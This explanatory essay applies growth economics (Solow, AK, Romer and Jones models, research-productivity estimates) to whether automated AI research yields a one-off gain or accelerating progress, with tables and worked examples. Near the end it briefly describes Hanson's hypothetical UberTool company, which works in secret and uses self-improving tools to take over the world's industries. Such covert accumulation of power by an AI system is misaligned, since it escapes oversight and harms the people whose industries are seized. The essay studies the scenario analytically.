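# Automated AI research in growth models: one-off gain or self-sustaining loop?

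## Levels, growth rates and reinvestment in growth theory

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies why output per person rises over decades. It separates changes that raise output once, to a permanently higher level, from changes that permanently raise its growth rate. The same distinction applies to automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI research and development, such as choosing experiments, writing code and training the next model. Better AI may speed up the research that produces better AI. Growth models make it fairly clear that a few specific quantities determine whether this loop gives a single gain or keeps going.

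### A compiler and a machine that builds machines

An optimizing compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor and makes the resulting program run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, a programmer can run it on its own source code to get a faster compiler. In *Recursion, Magic* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that a second pass adds nothing, because the faster compiler applies the same rules and so produces the same program from the same source code.

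Yudkowsky then considered a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried every optimization it knows, so making it faster does lead to further improvement. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster and, unrealistically as Yudkowsky says, the speedups it finds grow in proportion to the work it gets done. The second pass brings the total gain to 24%, and the third to 24.8%. Each round adds a fifth as much as the one before, so the feedback loop still produces only a one-off gain, with a limit of 20 + 4 + 0.8 + … = 20 / (1 − 0.2) = 25%.

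*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a review of growth models, describes an economy where machines do all the work, including making more machines. If each machine builds one more per year, 100 machines become 200, then 400, then 800. The number of machines at a given date is a stock, and the number built during a year is a flow. Here the flow is proportional to the stock, so the growth rate (flow divided by stock) stays at 100% a year. Growth at a constant rate is exponential, even when it is slow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) notes that productivity growth of 0.75% a year is also exponential. At that rate, productivity takes more than ninety years to double.

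If the machines also improve as their number grows, so that each builds one machine in the first year, two in the second and three in the third, the stock goes from 100 to 200, 600 and then 2,400. The growth rate rises each year, so growth is faster than exponential.

Some faster-than-exponential paths reach infinity at a finite date. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) gives an example with chip designers whose minds run as software on the chips they design. Suppose chip speed doubles for every eighteen months of work the designers experience. The first doubling takes eighteen calendar months. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into three years. The doublings accelerate because the output of research sets the speed of research. Yudkowsky did not offer the example as a forecast,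 and physical limits would stop the process well short of infinity.

### Saving in Solow's model and in the AK model

Economists worked through the same problem decades earlier, with capital (machines, buildings, equipment) in place of software. In the model that Robert Solow (1956) set out in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, a country saves a constant fraction of its output every year and invests it in more capital. In the usual textbook version, output is

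Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is an elasticity: the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another, other things held fixed. With α at one third, roughly capital's share of income, 1% more capital yields about a third of a percent more output. Returns to capital diminish, in other words. A worker's second computer helps less than the first did.

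Suppose the country raises its saving rate by 1%, say from 20% to 20.2%. This alone eventually raises capital by 1% and output by a third of a percent. The country saves part of the extra output too, which adds another third of a percent to capital and a ninth of a percent to output. The next round adds a twenty-seventh of a percent to output. The sum of 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … is one half, so long-run output rises by half a percent. The impatient compiler example has the same kind of series, with one fifth in place of one third.

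For larger changes, the exact rule is that long-run output is proportional to the saving rate raised to the power α/(1−α), which is one half here. If saving goes from 20% to 30% of output, output eventually rises by a factor of √1.5, or about 22%. After that it grows no faster than before. The long-run growth rate of output per worker equals the growth rate of technology, which Solow's model takes as given.

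The AK model drops diminishing returns. As Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, sets it out, output is simply Y = A × K, where A is now a constant: the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. The elasticity of output with respect to capital is one. If the country saves a fraction s and capital wears out at rate δ, then

growth rate = s × A − δ

If A = 0.35 and depreciation is 5% a year, a saving rate of 20% gives growth of 0.20 × 0.35 − 0.05 = 2% a year. Increasing the saving rate to 30% raises growth permanently to 5.5%.

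The table shows both economies after the same rise in saving. It assumes that in the Solow economy technology grows by 2% a year, the workforce grows by 1% and capital depreciates by 5%, while the AK economy has a constant workforce. "Extra output" compares each economy's output with what it would have been at 20% saving.

| Saving rises from 20% to 30% | Solow model | AK model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per worker before the change | 2% | 2% |
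| Growth just after the change | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Growth fifty years later | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| Extra output after ten years | 10% | 40% |
| Extra output after fifty years | 21% | 440% |
| Extra output in the long run | 22% | no limit |

In *On the mechanics of economic development*, Lucas (1988) distinguishes growth effects from level effects. On a balanced growth path, all quantities grow at constant rates. A growth effect changes the growth rate along that path, while a level effect raises or lowers the path without changing its slope. More saving has a level effect in Solow's model and a growth effect in the AK model. Lucas complained that even sophisticated discussions confuse the two. In his example, economists credited the removal of trade barriers with lasting growth, when standard theory predicted only a level effect.

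A level effect is easy to mistake for a growth effect because it takes time to arrive. With the numbers that Lucas fits to the American economy, an economy needs about eleven years to get halfway to its new path. In the table, both economies speed up right after the change, so an observer with two or three years of data would see an acceleration in each. A large level effect can also look small. Lucas gives the example of a reform that removes an inefficiency worth 5% of output, a gain he calls enormous. Spread over ten years, it adds only half a percentage point to annual growth, and the extra growth then stops.

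The two models also show that reinvestment alone does not produce exponential growth. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky likens the self-optimizing compiler to a man who buys one bond and spends the interest. If the man held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and put 80% of the interest into more bonds, his wealth would grow by 4% a year indefinitely, but only because the millionth dollar earns the same 5% as the first, which is the AK assumption. Solow's savers also reinvest every year, but they get only a level effect because returns to capital diminish. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without any acceleration. Yudkowsky accepted that a loop with weak enough returns peters out, but they disagreed about how strong the returns to better minds would be.

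### Ideas and objects

Solow's result implied that lasting growth comes from technology. In 1957 he split American growth into its sources and found that technical change had contributed more than capital accumulation (recounted in IMF, 2011). But his model did not explain where technology came from.

The economist Paul Romer's answer starts from a difference between ideas and objects. Objects are rival, meaning that while one person is using a machine or an hour of a doctor's time, nobody else can use it, whereas ideas are nonrival because any number of people can use them at once. Jones gives one of Romer's favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy, the discovery that a few minerals, salts and a little sugar in water can save a child dying of diarrhoea. Treating another child takes more of these ingredients, but nobody has to make the discovery again.

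Reinvesting in ideas differs from reinvesting in capital because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A company can double a pharmaceutical plant's output by building an identical plant and using the same recipe in both. If it also improves the recipe, output more than doubles. An extra computer makes one worker more productive, but the first spreadsheet program could make any number of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. Solow's diminishing returns apply to capital per worker, and reinvestment in ideas may or may not have diminishing returns too. Romer's 1990 model assumes it does not, which amounts to an AK model for ideas. In Jones's later version, ideas can become harder to find.

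AI research involves both sorts of thing. A better training algorithm is an idea, and a company that has it can use it on every chip it owns. The chips are objects. So are the electricity and the researchers' hours. (Nonrival does not mean free for all, by the way. Patents and trade secrets can keep an idea inside one company for years.)

### Three possible answers for automated AI research

Trammell and Korinek distinguish machines that self-replicate, because AI has automated production, from machines that self-improve, because AI has automated research. Automated AI research is the second kind. The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones. It is now called recursive self-improvement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines as AI systems helping to train their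 successors. This definition is loose, since a compiler also helps to compile its successor and nobody expects that to cause an explosion.

It is more useful to ask which outputs of AI research go back into AI research, and whether they yield enough to sustain the next round. *Sustained Strong Recursion* contains a simple test for the second part, which is to increase the stock and see how much the flow changes. Yudkowsky imagined giving engineers at the chip maker Intel, in 2008, computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He guessed that the next doubling of chip performance would then take them seventeen months instead of eighteen. At an eighteen-month doubling time, those computers would be about a hundred times better, while the pace of progress would rise by only about 6%, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.01. For the designers who run on their own chips, the elasticity is one, so chips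 64 times faster make progress 64 times faster.

The Intel figure was a guess by someone who said he did not work there. One commenter answered that nobody could design modern chips without modern computers to simulate them. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link up more of the old machines and pay somewhat more for computing. They never settled the question, and probably could not have without data on what Intel's engineers spend their time waiting for.

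EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the 1980s, is a closer test of self-improvement than the compiler, because much more of its output went back into improving itself. It worked with heuristics, rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases", and could apply some of them to improve the others, or even themselves. It became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. But according to *Recursion, Magic*, each batch of improvements led to too few new ones, and the program stalled even with Lenat pruning its rules by hand. One old program is weak evidence about modern AI, but it does show that being able to rewrite one's own methods is not enough to sustain improvement.

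There are three possible answers to the question, and they need fixed names.

A one-off gain is a level effect. AI makes research more productive, the level of technology ends up permanently higher than it would have been, and the long-run growth rate does not change. The gain may be large and may take years to arrive. The impatient compiler and the thriftier economy in Solow's model are both examples.

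A stronger loop amplifies growth but still needs growing outside inputs, such as researchers, chips or money. Each improvement leads to a further but smaller one, so growth fades if those inputs stop growing. Trammell and Korinek give an example from production. If the elasticity of output with respect to capital is α, the workforce is constant and technology improves at a rate set from outside, output grows at that rate divided by (1 − α). At today's α of about one third, technology growth of 1% a year gives output growth of 1.5%. If machines could replace workers everywhere and only land, with 5% of income, stayed fixed, α would be 0.95 and the same 1% would give 20%. In both economies, growth would die away if the outside improvement stopped.

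Self-sustaining acceleration needs no such push. Each improvement yields more than is needed to produce the next, so the growth rate rises as technology improves, even if the number of people, computing power and all other outside inputs stay fixed. The designers running on their own chips are the extreme case. In the AK model, which lies on the boundary between fading and accelerating growth, the growth rate stays constant.

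Yudkowsky divided the possibilities in a similar way in 2013, using a number k for the return on reinvested intelligence. He called the outcomes for AI a fizzle (k below one), a combustion (k slightly above one) and an explosion (k well above one). His example of combustion was the world economy, which has long grown roughly exponentially. He drew an analogy with a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In the first pile to go critical, at the University of Chicago in 1942, the neutron count rose and levelled off each time the physicists pulled the control rod out a little. Once k reached 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down.

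Growth theory disagrees with him about that illustration. Jones notes that research resources have also grown exponentially, while productivity growth has stayed fairly steady. On that reading, the world economy is a loop that amplifies a strong outside push, and its exponential growth is not evidence that the loop could sustain itself if the push stopped.

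## Test whether a better research tool raises growth or only the level

Jones reads the world economy as a loop that amplifies a strong outside push. That reading rests on an equation for how research effort produces new technology, and the same equation is the place to start when assessing any claim that AI has sped up AI research. Suppose a laboratory adopts a tool that doubles its research productivity once. Whether the tool has a growth effect or only a level effect depends on how quickly further progress gets harder, which the equation represents with the exponent β.

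### The research equation

new technology per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research effort, the combined input from people, AI systems and experiments. A is the level of technology. Research productivity, δ, is how much new technology a given effort yields at a given level of A. A better tool raises δ. (This δ is unrelated to the δ used for depreciation in the AK model.)

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the new technology produced per year. If λ is 0.5, doubling it yields only 1.41 times as much, perhaps because several teams work on the same idea.

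The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

If β is 0, A drops out of the equation, and the same effort produces the same percentage improvement however advanced the technology is. If β is 1, the same effort adds the same absolute amount each year, a shrinking percentage of a growing total. If β is above 1, even the absolute amount falls as technology advances. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help later researchers, but less than proportionately. With β at 0.5, for example, technology that is four times as advanced lets the same effort produce twice as much new technology per year, but the growth rate halves.

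Now let research effort grow at a constant rate n. The top of the fraction then grows at λn a year, and the bottom grows at β times the growth rate of technology. If the top grows faster, the growth rate rises, which makes the bottom grow faster too until it catches up. If the bottom grows faster, the growth rate falls until the two match. They match when λn equals β times the growth rate, so

long-run growth rate = λn / β

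With λ at 1, β at 2 and effort growing by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year in the long run. The formula includes the growth rate of effort, but not the amount of effort or δ. So when β is above zero, a tool that changes δ once cannot change long-run growth. The formula does not apply when β is zero, because it divides by β.

### One tool in three models

Suppose a tool doubles δ in a single day and never improves again. Suppose also that λ is 1 and that technology grew by 3% a year before the tool arrived.

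Romer's 1990 model sets β to zero. Growth is then δ × R, and doubling δ permanently raises it from 3% to 6% with the same research staff. Technology is twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been after 23 years, and four times as advanced after 46. But in this model, doubling the research staff also doubles growth, and if the staff keeps growing, the growth rate keeps rising.

*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) modified Romer's model to fit the record of industrial countries by letting β exceed zero. If β = 1 and effort grows by 3% a year, λn/β is 3% with or without the tool. Because β is 1, the number of points technology gains each year depends only on δ and R. Suppose technology starts at 100. Without the tool, the yearly gain starts at 3 points and doubles every 23 years, as effort does. After 23 years, technology has reached 200 and is gaining 6 points a year,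 which is still 3%.

With the tool, each year's gain is twice as large, so growth immediately rises to 6%. After 23 years technology has risen 200 points to 300 and is gaining 12 points a year, or 4%. After 46 years it is at 700 instead of 400, and growth has fallen to 3.4%. Eventually growth returns to 3%, with technology twice as high as it would have been without the tool.

Long-run growth is the same with and without the tool, so δ × R^λ / A^β in the growth equation must be the same too. Doubling δ therefore doubles A^β in the long run, which multiplies A by 2^(1/β). A ends up 4 times as high if β is 0.5, twice as high if β is 1, and 1.26 times as high if β is 3.

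In the third version β is still 1 but research effort stays fixed. Without the tool, technology gains 3 points every year, a pattern that Groth (2016), in *Robustness issues and scale effects*, calls arithmetic growth. The growth rate falls from 3% to 1.5% by the time technology reaches 200, and keeps falling towards zero. The tool raises the gain to 6 points a year. The laboratory then reaches in ten years what would have taken it twenty, but it also reaches the harder problems sooner. Growth starts at 6%, falls to 3% after 17 years and then also keeps falling towards zero.

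Each cell in the table gives the growth rate, followed by technology as a multiple of what it would have been without the tool.

| Time since the tool arrived | β = 0, fixed effort (Romer) | β = 1, effort growing 3% a year (Jones) | β = 1, fixed effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 6%, 1.00 | 6%, 1.00 | 6%, 1.00 |
| 3 years | 6%, 1.09 | 5.5%, 1.09 | 5.1%, 1.08 |
| 23 years | 6%, 2.0 | 4.0%, 1.5 | 2.5%, 1.4 |
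| 50 years | 6%, 4.5 | 3.4%, 1.8 | 1.5%, 1.6 |
| 100 years | 6%, 20 | 3.1%, 1.95 | 0.9%, 1.75 |
| Long run | 6%, no limit | 3%, 2 | towards 0%, 2 |

After three years, the tool has raised technology by 8% or 9% in all three columns. The growth rates differ by less than a percentage point, and year-to-year variation could easily hide that difference. As with the rise in saving, three years of data is too little to distinguish a permanent doubling from a gain that will fade.

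The confusion lasts longer when research effort grows more slowly. In the middle column, half of the eventual gain arrives in the time research effort takes to double. A few years of data may be enough to see the boost fading if effort doubles every two years, but they are not enough if it doubles every twenty.

If the tool keeps improving, so that δ rises by m percent every year, long-run growth is (λn + m)/β. Steady improvement from outside therefore raises the growth rate for as long as it continues. AI might supply that improvement itself, but modeling this requires an additional equation for how better AI adds to research effort.

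### Research staff multiplied and growth did not

Economists have looked for β mainly in the history of whole economies. In *Growth and Ideas* (2005), Jones starts by observing that American income per person had grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, so steadily that extending the trend from 1870 to 1929 gave a figure close to the level when he was writing. Meanwhile, the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the five largest rich economies (France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States) rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993.

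If β were zero and λ were 1, growth should have risen eightfold too, from about 2% a year to about 16%. Even with λ at 0.5, it should have nearly tripled. The evidence is less clear for spending than for staff, because most of the rise in total research spending as a share of the American economy came before 1960. Jones points out that a clear upward trend reappears when defence and space research are excluded.

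The simplest explanation is that β is above zero, so each further percent of progress takes more effort, and the extra researchers have kept growth where it was. Research effort rose eightfold over 43 years, or about 4.8% a year. If that sustained growth of about 2% a year, λ/β is roughly 0.4.

In Romer's model, a subsidy that moves more people into research raises growth permanently, but in Jones's it raises the level of income and speeds up growth only during the transition to that level. In *Growth*, a short survey of the competing models, Jones (1998) acknowledges that many growth theorists disliked this result and the implication that exponential growth cannot continue without population growth. Several of them looked for another explanation of the same facts.

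### More products instead of harder ideas

Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt and others proposed what economists now call second-generation models, which start from the fact that a larger economy makes more kinds of product and each kind needs its own research. Young (1995), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, gives contraceptives as an example. Having more types makes the average user better off, but if each type needs its own researchers, a bigger market can employ more researchers without any single type improving faster.

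On this account, the number of products grew along with the eightfold rise in research staff, so the effort per product hardly changed. Within each product β can still be zero, in which case a tool that doubles δ would permanently double the rate at which every product improves, even with a constant population. With one added assumption, the models explain the steady growth of the twentieth century and keep Romer's growth effect.

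Jones replied in 1998 that the assumption has to hold exactly, a requirement economists call a knife-edge condition. Suppose the number of products grows in proportion to population raised to some power v. The second-generation models need v to be exactly 1, so that products and population grow in step. If v is below 1, research effort per product keeps rising, and so does growth, the prediction that discredited the first models. If v is above 1, effort per product falls towards zero, and the only remaining growth comes from adding products and is proportional to population growth, as in Jones's own model. The second-generation models also need β to be zero within each product.

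The objection is decisive over an infinite horizon but much weaker over the next fifty years. If population grows by 1% a year and v is 0.9, research per product grows by 0.1% a year and takes almost seven centuries to double. Jones conceded something similar in 2005, when he wrote that nothing in the evidence rules out a β of 0.05, and that such an economy could not behave very differently from one with a β of zero. He also wrote in his 1998 survey that only empirical estimates can show which class of models fits best.

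### Growth per researcher within single products

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) supplied such estimates in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, using a design that tests the second-generation models. If extra researchers only spread out over more products, constant research effort within any one product should still produce constant growth. They therefore studied individual products, industries and firms, dividing the growth rate in each case by the effective number of researchers, measured as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. They call the result research productivity. In the research equation with λ = 1, it equals δ/A^β and can fall while δ stays the same, so "growth per researcher" is a less misleading name here.

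The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so growth per researcher fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level within a single line of products. The paper also found declines in every other case it examined. For the American economy as a whole, growth per researcher has fallen about 5% a year since the 1930s. At that rate it halves roughly every fourteen years, so research effort must double in the same time to keep growth constant.

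This is strong evidence that variety did not absorb all the extra effort. It is weaker evidence about research that opens up entirely new kinds of product, because the method requires something that can be counted over several decades, such as transistors.

With λ at 1, β is the rate at which growth per researcher declines divided by the growth rate of technology, so a steep decline can occur with a low β if technology is growing fast enough. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.1 for the whole economy. In chips, growth per researcher fell by about 7% a year, faster than in the economy, but chips also improved far faster. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the research workforce grew only a fifth as fast as chip efficiency, which implies a λ/β of about 5, or a β of 0.2 if λ is 1. They add that this holds only if chip research did not benefit from advances in other industries. β also depends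 on what counts as technology. Doubling transistor density is a very different achievement from doubling national productivity, so a β from one field can't be carried over directly to another, and AI software needs its own estimate.

Other economists have estimated much lower values of β, even for ordinary industry. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) review two of these estimates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*. Ang and Madsen, using data on 26 countries from 1870 to 2010, got the equivalent of β = 0.02. But they measured research effort relative to population, as a stand-in for the number of products, which removed most of the rise in effort that β would otherwise have to explain. Klüppel and Knott measured research productivity directly and got a β slightly below zero. They agree that growth per researcher has declined overall, but suspect that companies have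 become worse at organising research. In the equation, that would be a falling δ instead of a positive β, and better management could reverse it.

Trammell and Korinek point out a further difficulty. Bloom and colleagues' data imply a λ/β of about one third for the economy, but cannot show whether both exponents are high or both are very low. If both were very low, progress would hardly get harder, but extra researchers would add almost nothing, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence.

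Even when the ratio λ/β is the same, the long-run effect of a better research tool depends heavily on β. If research effort grows by 4.8% a year, long-run growth is 1.6% both with λ = 1 and β = 3 and with λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3. A tool that doubles δ initially lifts growth to 3.2% in both cases. After fourteen years, growth has fallen to about 2.1% in the first case but is still 3.0% in the second. The tool eventually raises technology by 26% in the first case and tenfold in the second, although the tenfold gain would take centuries. Doubling the number of researchers would raise technology by 26% in both cases, because that gain depends only on λ/β.

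The evidence supports a β above zero for most measured research, so a one-time improvement in tools should have a level effect. The size of that effect, and how many years it would look like faster growth, are much less certain.

### Misreading a speed-up

Transitional growth can look like a steady trend for much longer than three years. Jones (2002) pointed out that less than a quarter of American adults had finished high school in 1940 and more than 80% had by 1993, and that the share of workers doing research tripled between 1950 and 1993. Because neither share can exceed 100%, in almost any growth model such increases raise growth only temporarily, with a lasting effect only on the level of income. Yet American growth looked steady throughout.

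Almeida and colleagues report a later calculation by Jones, in which population growth accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of that steady growth of roughly 2% a year over the past 75 years. Jones attributes the rest to overlapping one-off gains from better education, better use of people and resources, and a rising share of effort going into research. When those gains run out, the same formula, with λ/β at one third and population growing by 1% a year, gives long-run growth of 0.3% a year.

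People can also easily credit a tool with growth that came from a larger research budget. Chip designers have had better software every year since the 1970s, and someone looking only at the steady doubling of transistor counts might credit the software and miss the 18-fold rise in the number of researchers.

The growth equation shows what to correct for. With every change written as a factor (1.5 for a rise of 50%), the tool's contribution is

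change in δ = change in growth rate × (change in A)^β / (change in R)^λ

Suppose an AI laboratory introduces a coding assistant, and two years later its algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given performance) is growing 60% faster than before. Its research effort has also risen by 50%. If λ is 1 and β is zero, the extra effort accounts for most of the increase, and research productivity rose by only 1.6/1.5, or about 7%. If λ is 0.5 instead, the extra effort contributed less, and research productivity rose by 31%.

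Correcting for β raises the estimate of the tool's effect. If algorithmic efficiency doubled over those two years, and β and λ are both 1, growth would have halved had research productivity and effort stayed the same. Research productivity must then have risen by a factor of 1.6 × 2/1.5, or about 2.1. The same speed-up is compatible with a tool that did very little and with one that more than doubled research productivity, so the laboratory would need estimates of both exponents to tell which it had.

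## Calculate what happens when AI supplies the research effort

In the examples so far, research effort depended on how many people a laboratory hired, and its level of technology did not affect that number. Once AI systems do the research, better AI increases research effort.

### Full automation on fixed hardware

In the simplest case, AI systems do every research task and the laboratory never gets another chip. Suppose its chips can run 1,000 AI researchers. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, and the gain applies to running AI systems as well as training them, each researcher needs half as much computing power, so the same chips can run 2,000. Research effort R is then proportional to A. With A in place of R, the growth equation becomes

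growth rate of A = δ × A^λ / A^β = δ × A^(λ−β)

More advanced technology now raises growth by supplying more researchers, but lowers it by leaving harder problems. Growth speeds up if λ/β is above one. This ratio is r, the returns to research, which measures how many times A doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain the condition without algebra. They imagine a system that turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of the output. The two reinvested units make inputs grow by 1%. Once there are 400 units of input, 1% growth takes four units, so output must have doubled to 40 to maintain that rate. If output has reached 50, inputs grow by 1.25%, and if it has reached only 30, they grow by 0.75%. All these cases have a feedback loop, but growth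 accelerates only if output more than doubles when inputs double.

Research inputs are counted cumulatively, so a year of work by 200 people counts twice as much as a year of work by 100. This is because technology builds on all past effort and does not double on the day a laboratory doubles its staff.

Research effort may not rise exactly in proportion to A, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition that allows for this. In terms of the research equation, it is

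loop strength s = r × (percentage rise in R caused by a 1% rise in A)

Loop strength, s, is the further percentage rise in A that a 1% rise in A eventually causes by improving research. If s is above one, the acceleration is self-sustaining. With full automation on fixed hardware, the second factor is one, so s equals r. That factor would be smaller if AI could do only some of the research tasks, and larger if better software made each AI researcher more capable as well as reducing the compute it needs.

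### Ten doublings at three loop strengths

If β = 1 and the first doubling of A takes one year, each later doubling takes 2^(1−s) times as long as the one before.

| Loop strength | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total | Twenty doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 42 months | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
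| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

At a loop strength of 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and infinitely many of them fit into about 7.7 years. This is called a finite-time singularity, and it occurs in any model with a constant loop strength above one. No real technology becomes infinite, so the model must stop applying before then. Davidson and colleagues expect the loop strength to fall below one eventually in any such process, for example as the technology approaches a physical limit. The acceleration would then be one part of an S-shaped curve.

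AI does all the research in every row of the table, so full automation alone doesn't determine whether progress fades, stays exponential or accelerates. That depends on r, which economists have to estimate from data. As with the one-off tools, early data would be little help in telling these cases apart, because after two doublings the fastest is only about three months ahead of the slowest.

Loop strength determines whether growth accelerates, but the pace also depends on β. Each doubling takes 2^(β(1−s)) times as long as the one before. If s stays at 1.2 but β is 0.5, the model reaches infinity after about 15 years instead of 7.7.

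Davidson and colleagues cite human population growth as a historical case of r above one. More people could farm more land, and some of them found better ways of farming, so food supply more than doubled when population did. By their figures, the world's population took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million in the year 0, and the next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The early figures are rough, but a loop with r above one seems to have operated at least once, over many centuries.

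### What a loop below the threshold does

A loop strength below one can still have large effects. Suppose AI does all the research and the laboratory's computing power grows at a rate n. Research effort then grows at n + g, where g is the growth rate of A, because each chip also runs more AI researchers as A rises. On a balanced growth path A grows r times as fast as research effort, so g = r × (n + g). Solving for g, with s equal to r, gives

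long-run growth rate = r × n / (1 − s)

If better AI did not add to research effort, the growth rate would be r × n. The loop therefore multiplies long-run growth by 1/(1−s). With r at 0.8 and computing power growing by 10% a year, growth would be 8% without the loop and is 40% with it. Research effort then grows by 10% + 40% = 50%, and 0.8 times 50% is 40%. But if computing power stops growing, n is zero and so is long-run growth, however close s is to one.

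The loop also enlarges a one-off gain. With β = 1 and no loop, a tool that doubles research productivity once eventually doubles A. With a loop strength of 0.5, that doubling improves research enough to cause another half a doubling, which causes another quarter, and so on. These add up to two doublings (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), so A ends up 4 times as high as it would have been without the tool. At a loop strength of 0.8, the series 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … adds up to five doublings, and A ends up 32 times as high. With a loop strength of s, the total is 1/(1−s) doublings, the same geometric series as in the impatient compiler example, which used percentage points.

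The table shows how the gain builds up if outside inputs are fixed and the next doubling would have taken a year without the tool. It lists A as a multiple of its value without the tool.

| Loop strength | After one year | After ten years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1.0 | 2 | about 1,000 | no limit |

Near the threshold, a small error in s causes a large error in the forecast. If the true value is 0.9 instead of 0.8, the same tool eventually yields ten doublings instead of five, or a factor of about 1,000 instead of 32.

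People can also easily put the wrong number into 1/(1−s). Cunningham and colleagues give a second form of their test, which adds the direct effect of A on new discoveries (1−β) to its effect through AI researchers (λ, under full automation) and checks whether the sum is above one. Both forms always put a model on the same side of the threshold, but they usually give different numbers. With β at 0.5 and λ at 0.4, the sum is 0.9 while the loop strength s is 0.8. The loop therefore multiplies growth by 5, but using 0.9 for s would give 10.

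### The premise missing from Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that such a machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

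The argument gives a good reason to think that research effort rises with A, but it contains no premise about how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose the first machine is twice as good at design as the people who built it, and each doubling of design ability yields half a doubling in the next machine. The second machine is then 2.8 times as good as people, the third 3.4 times and the fourth 3.7 times. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none exceeds four times human ability. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection to Good, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a bottleneck interrupts the loop.

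The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise and called it the proportionality thesis. As Yudkowsky quotes it, an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If the increases are percentages, this means a loop strength of exactly one. The thesis is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

### Yudkowsky on returns to reinvested intelligence

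In his 2013 report, which opens with Good's paragraph, Yudkowsky tried to turn Good's "unquestionably" into a quantitative question. He asked how much more thinking an AI can do after it has used its thinking to get better algorithms, faster chips or more chips, and called this quantity returns on cognitive reinvestment. His fizzle, combustion and explosion correspond to low, medium and high returns, and he gave an argument for each.

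The argument that AI self-improvement would fizzle out comes from computer science, where many problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. An AI that puts w units of work into improving itself would then gain only log(w) units. If w is 1,000, the first round yields 6.908 units (using natural logarithms). Adding those to the original 1,000 yields 6.915 in the second round, and a third round gives the same figure to three decimal places.

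As evidence for an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence did not seem to need exponentially more natural selection. He also noted that people have never been able to use what they gained from their discoveries to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could make similar improvements to itself.

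Both arguments are hard to turn into a value of r. Natural selection is a very different input from research, and the time between two species is weak evidence of how quickly problems in AI software get harder. Yudkowsky himself was cautious about such comparisons. He listed about a dozen historical growth curves, from chess programs to the number of books written in Europe, and concluded that no single law covered them.

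He also made a more direct argument from computer chips. If the difficulty of improving chips rose fast enough to prevent an explosion, he reasoned, human engineers should have made slower-than-exponential progress, but Moore's law shows that they did better. The argument would hold if the number of engineers had stayed the same. But with r at 0.8 and research staff growing by 5% a year, technology grows at a steady 4% a year, and the loop still fades if AI takes over the research on fixed hardware. His conclusion may still be correct for chips, because Trammell and Korinek calculate that λ/β is about 5.

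### Hanson on the wider economy

Hanson mainly questioned where the research effort comes from. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects their exchanges, begins with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company plans to work in private, using each of its tools to improve the others, until it can take over the world's industries. Hanson accepted that such cycles exist and contribute to growth, but he argued that they usually run out quickly and that only three in history (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) had a large and lasting effect on world growth rates.

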